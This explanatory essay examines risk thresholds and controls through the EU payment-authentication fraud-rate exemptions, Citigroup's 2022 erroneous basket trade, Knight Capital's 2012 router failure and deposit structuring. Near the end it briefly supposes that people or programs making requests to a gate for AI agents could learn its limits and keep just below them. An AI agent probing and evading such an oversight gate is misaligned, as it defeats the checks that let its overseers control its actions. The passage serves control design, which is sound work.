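EU law requires strong authentication for most online payments, but a payment provider, such as a bank or card processor, can skip it when the risk is low. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) sets three conditions for this exemption. The payment must be within a limit, the provider's fraud rate must be low enough for that limit, and a real-time check must find no warning sign, such as abnormal spending or malware. The provider must also combine the risk factors into a score for each payment, but it can set its own threshold for that score.

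The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) gives the limits:

| Payment of up to | Highest fraud rate, cards | Highest fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.010% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05 percent can therefore exempt card payments of up to €250. If its rate rises to 0.08 percent and stays there, the limit falls to €100, and it loses the exemption if the rate stays above 0.13 percent. The provider must tell its regulator as soon as it exceeds a reference rate. It must stop using the exemption for payments in that range after two consecutive quarters above the rate, and it can start again after one quarter at or below that rate.

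Most thresholds in use change only when somebody decides to change them, but this one tightens automatically when outcomes worsen. A hospital could do the same by halving its permit threshold whenever the harm rate among renewals exceeded 1 percent for two quarters. Harm would be harder to measure than fraud, because customers usually notice missing money and report it, whereas a patient may never connect an injury with a renewal. Even for payments, fraud can stay too high for about six months before the limit falls.

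The regulation's chapter *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote payments of one type divided by the value of all remote payments of that type, over 90 days. The total includes payments with and without strong authentication, as the EU's banking regulator, the EBA, has confirmed. The selective risk of the exempted payments can therefore be much higher than the fraud rate. Suppose a provider exempts 10 percent of its card payments by value, and 0.4 percent of that value is fraudulent, compared with 0.02 percent of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.058 percent, low enough to exempt payments of up to €250, even though the rate among exempted payments is 20 times that of the others. Providers must record the fraud rate for exempted payments separately, but their right to the exemption doesn't depend on it.

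Most card payments involve two providers, one for the customer and one for the shop. The EBA says that only the provider applying the exemption needs a fraud rate below the reference rate. A shop whose provider has lost the exemption could therefore switch to a provider that still has it, although the customer's provider can still insist on authentication.

For cards, the fraud rate multiplied by the largest payment is 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500, so the last row is about three times as strict as the others. The limits therefore don't seem to follow from a single cost of authentication, which would give about the same figure in every row. This is only a rough check, because the rates are averages for a provider, not scores for individual payments.

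#### Whether the limits are still current

The table is still EU law in late 2026, but the EU is replacing the legislation behind it. According to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026), the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for the European Parliament's vote. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so late 2028 at the earliest. The EBA also has to write new technical standards, so the limits may change.

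The new regulation also changes the cost of error. If a fraudster pretends to be the customer's own bank, the bank will have to refund the full amount, provided the customer promptly tells the bank and the police. This gives banks a reason to move from the third row of the earlier table towards the second for that kind of scam. Customers have no such right after investment or romance scams, so banks will have less reason to tighten their thresholds for those.

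### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million to offset the risk from a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the order and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the software created a basket of orders to sell 349 different shares worth $444 billion in total.

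Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the company a total of £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the following figures for the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
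| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The company's *hard blocks*, which a trader could not override, applied to each stock separately and stopped any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trading system then rejected seven orders because markets were closed or data were missing. An algorithm started to sell the rest in small pieces scheduled over the whole day, which kept most of the basket off the market. Other controls suspended 242 orders during this process.

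The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled everything about 14 minutes after the selling began. The company had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then and went on to lose $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close. The controls and the cancellation stopped the sale of 99.7 percent of the mistaken basket, but the company sold 24 times what the trader had meant to sell.

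#### Warnings that one click dismissed

Before the orders left the trader's screen, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 came from hard blocks and 646 from *soft blocks*, which a trader could override. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling through the list, and dismissed all 646 soft warnings with one click.

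One soft block compared the value of the whole basket with a limit of $100 million. It triggered, but the software was missing market data, so it displayed only a message that it could not find the total. The message was also at the bottom of the list.

The same missing data had already misled the trader. One field on the order screen normally multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. Without a price, the software used −1, and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting to see 58 million and went ahead. Substituting −1 for a missing price is the same fault as storing an unmeasured potassium level as "no contraindication". A gate that failed closed would have treated the price as unknown and held the basket until somebody supplied it.

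The FCA criticised the pop-up's design and argued that good warnings help traders to pause and check an order. The list was certainly poorly designed, but shortening it might not have been enough. After dismissing the warnings, the trader also clicked OK on a second pop-up that showed the number of orders left and their correct total, about $196 billion. Someone who has just seen the number they expected has little reason to read another confirmation carefully.

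A soft block, like a dismissible drug alert, leaves the decision with the person who made the mistake. Sending the basket to a second person would have deferred the decision. This would have delayed large orders by a few minutes, and the second person could still have approved by reflex, but they would not have started with the number 58 million in mind.

#### Whether another limit would have stopped the order

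Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the limit in May 2022 was $4 billion. The London desk had no hard block on total value. The FCA concluded that such a block would have cancelled the entire basket, and Citigroup added one in London 11 days after the incident.

Lowering the $2 billion limit on individual shares, which the company later cut to $250 million, would have helped much less. The 291 orders that passed the hard blocks totaled $196 billion, and none was over $2 billion, so at most 220 of them could have been worth $250 million or less. Up to $55 billion of orders could therefore still have gone through under the lower limit. A limit on single orders does not control their total, just as a threshold on single actions does not control accumulated risk.

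The hard blocks stopped 58 of the 349 orders, which was reason to suspect the whole basket, but each refusal affected only one share. A rule that held the basket whenever any order in it hit a hard block would have stopped the incident without any change to the thresholds. It might also delay some legitimate baskets because of a problem with a single share, so the company would need to know how often that happens.

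Another suitable limit applied only to orders sent directly to an exchange. The software blocked any of these orders that exceeded 95 percent of the stock's normal daily trading volume. Orders sent through the company's trading algorithms had only a soft block, at 30 percent. The FCA found that the 95 percent hard block would have cancelled every order in the basket. This was a failure of mediation, because the basket's orders never passed through the hard block.

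One threshold had become too loose. A control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the limit from 5 to 15 percent because the pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. On the day of the incident, the control suspended only eight orders. With the old limit, it would have suspended more and reduced the sales, though only after the selling had begun to move prices. The EU's payment rule avoids this problem because the provider has to calculate its fraud rate every quarter, and the result determines the limit.

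Even the $4 billion limit catches only very large errors, since it is 69 times the trader's intended order. If the trader had typed one zero too many in the correct field, the basket would have been worth $580 million, well within the limit. The main protection would then have been the soft block at $100 million, which depends on someone reading the warning. A hard limit near $100 million might catch more mistakes but would also stop many genuine orders. For baskets between $100 million and $4 billion, approval by a second person makes more sense than a block or a warning.

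The people watching the trades did not make up for the missing block. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

The company had tested its controls one system at a time, which, as the PRA points out, can't reveal gaps between systems. Sending an oversized basket through a test copy of the whole chain could have shown that no hard block applied to the total.

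### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American trading firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router received 212 small customer orders and turned them into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake, and lost more than $460 million.

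The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains how this happened:

1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.
3. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
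4. On 1 August, orders with that switch turned on reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.

#### The limit that no software enforced

Many of the unwanted shares went into an internal account with a limit of $2 million. No software connected this limit to the router, so nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Staff had to know each limit and compare positions against it themselves. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

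Changing the value of Knight's $2 million limit would have made almost no difference, because the limit wasn't connected to the router. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. If they built up evenly, they passed $2 million in less than a second. At that rate, an enforced limit of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, and the loss might have been nearer $14 million than $460 million. Enforcing exactly $2 million might also have interrupted normal business, because the account temporarily held several kinds of positions.

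A size limit on each order would not have helped either, because the trades averaged about 100 shares each and every order could have looked harmless. The error was visible only in the total, or by comparing customers' orders with those the router was sending out, which Knight did not do.

Knight's checks came before the router. The 212 customer orders passed them because nothing was wrong with those orders. The router then created new orders, which no adequate check examined before they reached the exchange. Complete mediation requires a check after the last program that can change or create an action. A gate that approves an AI agent's plan does not meet this requirement if other software later turns the plan into tool calls.

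American law already required cumulative limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires firms to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate". It also covers orders that exceed reasonable size or price limits, individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates. The SEC (2013) said when it announced a $12 million penalty that Knight's review of its controls had largely consisted of listing them and confirming that they worked as intended. Knight did not consider in the review what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so its existing rules could have passed every test without covering that case.

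#### Warnings and an attempted repair

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, each with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not normally read them when they arrived. Citigroup's warnings did interrupt the person placing the order, but neither firm's trades had to wait for someone to respond.

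While the router was still sending orders, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because those servers still had Power Peg, and incoming orders started it there too. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Going back to an earlier version is reasonable if that version is known to be safe. When nobody knows the cause of a fault, stopping new orders is the better choice, although the firm still has to deal with the positions it already holds.

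### Behaviour just below a known limit

The errors at Citigroup and Knight were accidental, but some people deliberately stay below a limit when they know where it is. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Some customers avoid the report by splitting a larger sum into smaller transactions. This has been a federal crime since 1986, even if the money was obtained legally.

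A published threshold can change the data it applies to. A deposit slightly below $10,000 was unremarkable before the reporting rule, but afterwards it might be a sign of evasion. A risk model trained on older deposits would miss that sign. Requests to a gate for AI agents could change in the same way if the people or programs making them learn its limits.

Some people split transactions for ordinary reasons. In May 2018, a Citigroup desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price. The exchange rejected orders above €20 million, so staff split the purchase in two. They sent only the first part before the market closed and did not notice in time that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The unmatched purchase of 2 million shares pushed up the price and cost the company $2.7 million. The PRA reports that Citigroup later changed its software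 to keep orders within each exchange's limit. The exchange's rule limited the size of each order but not a firm's total trading, and splitting the order by hand created a new risk.

#### Cumulative rules

The usual response to splitting is to add up related transactions. American banks must treat several cash transactions as one if they know that the same person made them, or had them made, on the same day. EU payment law has a similar rule for small online payments. A provider can skip strong authentication for payments of up to €30, but only until the payments since the last strong authentication exceed €100 in total or five in number, depending on which test the provider uses.

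The larger exemption, for payments of up to €500, deals with the problem less directly. Fraudsters who keep their payments below the limit still raise the provider's fraud rate, and a high enough rate lowers the limit. This works without identifying the fraudsters, but the provider's honest customers also have to authenticate more often.

A cumulative rule needs a record of earlier transactions and a reliable way to decide which ones belong together. If it counts by account, it can miss one person with several accounts. If it counts by address, it may combine the payments of unrelated people who share a building. People can also learn to keep their total below the threshold. Counting over a longer period makes this harder, but it catches more customers who happen to make many small payments.

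#### Pattern rules

Banks also look for patterns, such as repeated transactions just below a limit. These rules can catch behaviour that limits on totals miss, but most of the customers they flag may be innocent. Suppose 50 of a bank's 100,000 business customers are splitting deposits to avoid triggering reports. A rule that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 40 offenders and about 1,000 honest businesses, so about 96 percent of its flags would be wrong.

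A shop that takes in a similar amount of cash each week may regularly deposit slightly less than the limit. Whether a customer has broken the law depends on why they split the money, and a bank's records don't contain the reason. A pattern of such deposits is therefore a better reason to defer than to block. The US tax service used to seize money from small businesses because of such patterns, including some that had earned the money legally. In October 2014, it changed its policy to focus on money from illegal sources.

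Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder to stay just below it, but someone who can make many requests may still work out roughly where it is. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest customer to challenge a refusal. A bank can instead publish its limits and review a random sample of permitted transactions, so that staying below the limits doesn't guarantee avoiding scrutiny. This takes reviewers' time, but it also lets the bank estimate the error rate among permitted transactions.

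Cumulative and pattern rules do not help when people change what they report instead of how much they request. A patient who learns that mentioning bruises sends an apixaban renewal to a physician may not mention them next time. To detect the omission, the prescription service would need information from another source, such as a blood test or a pharmacist who sees the patient.
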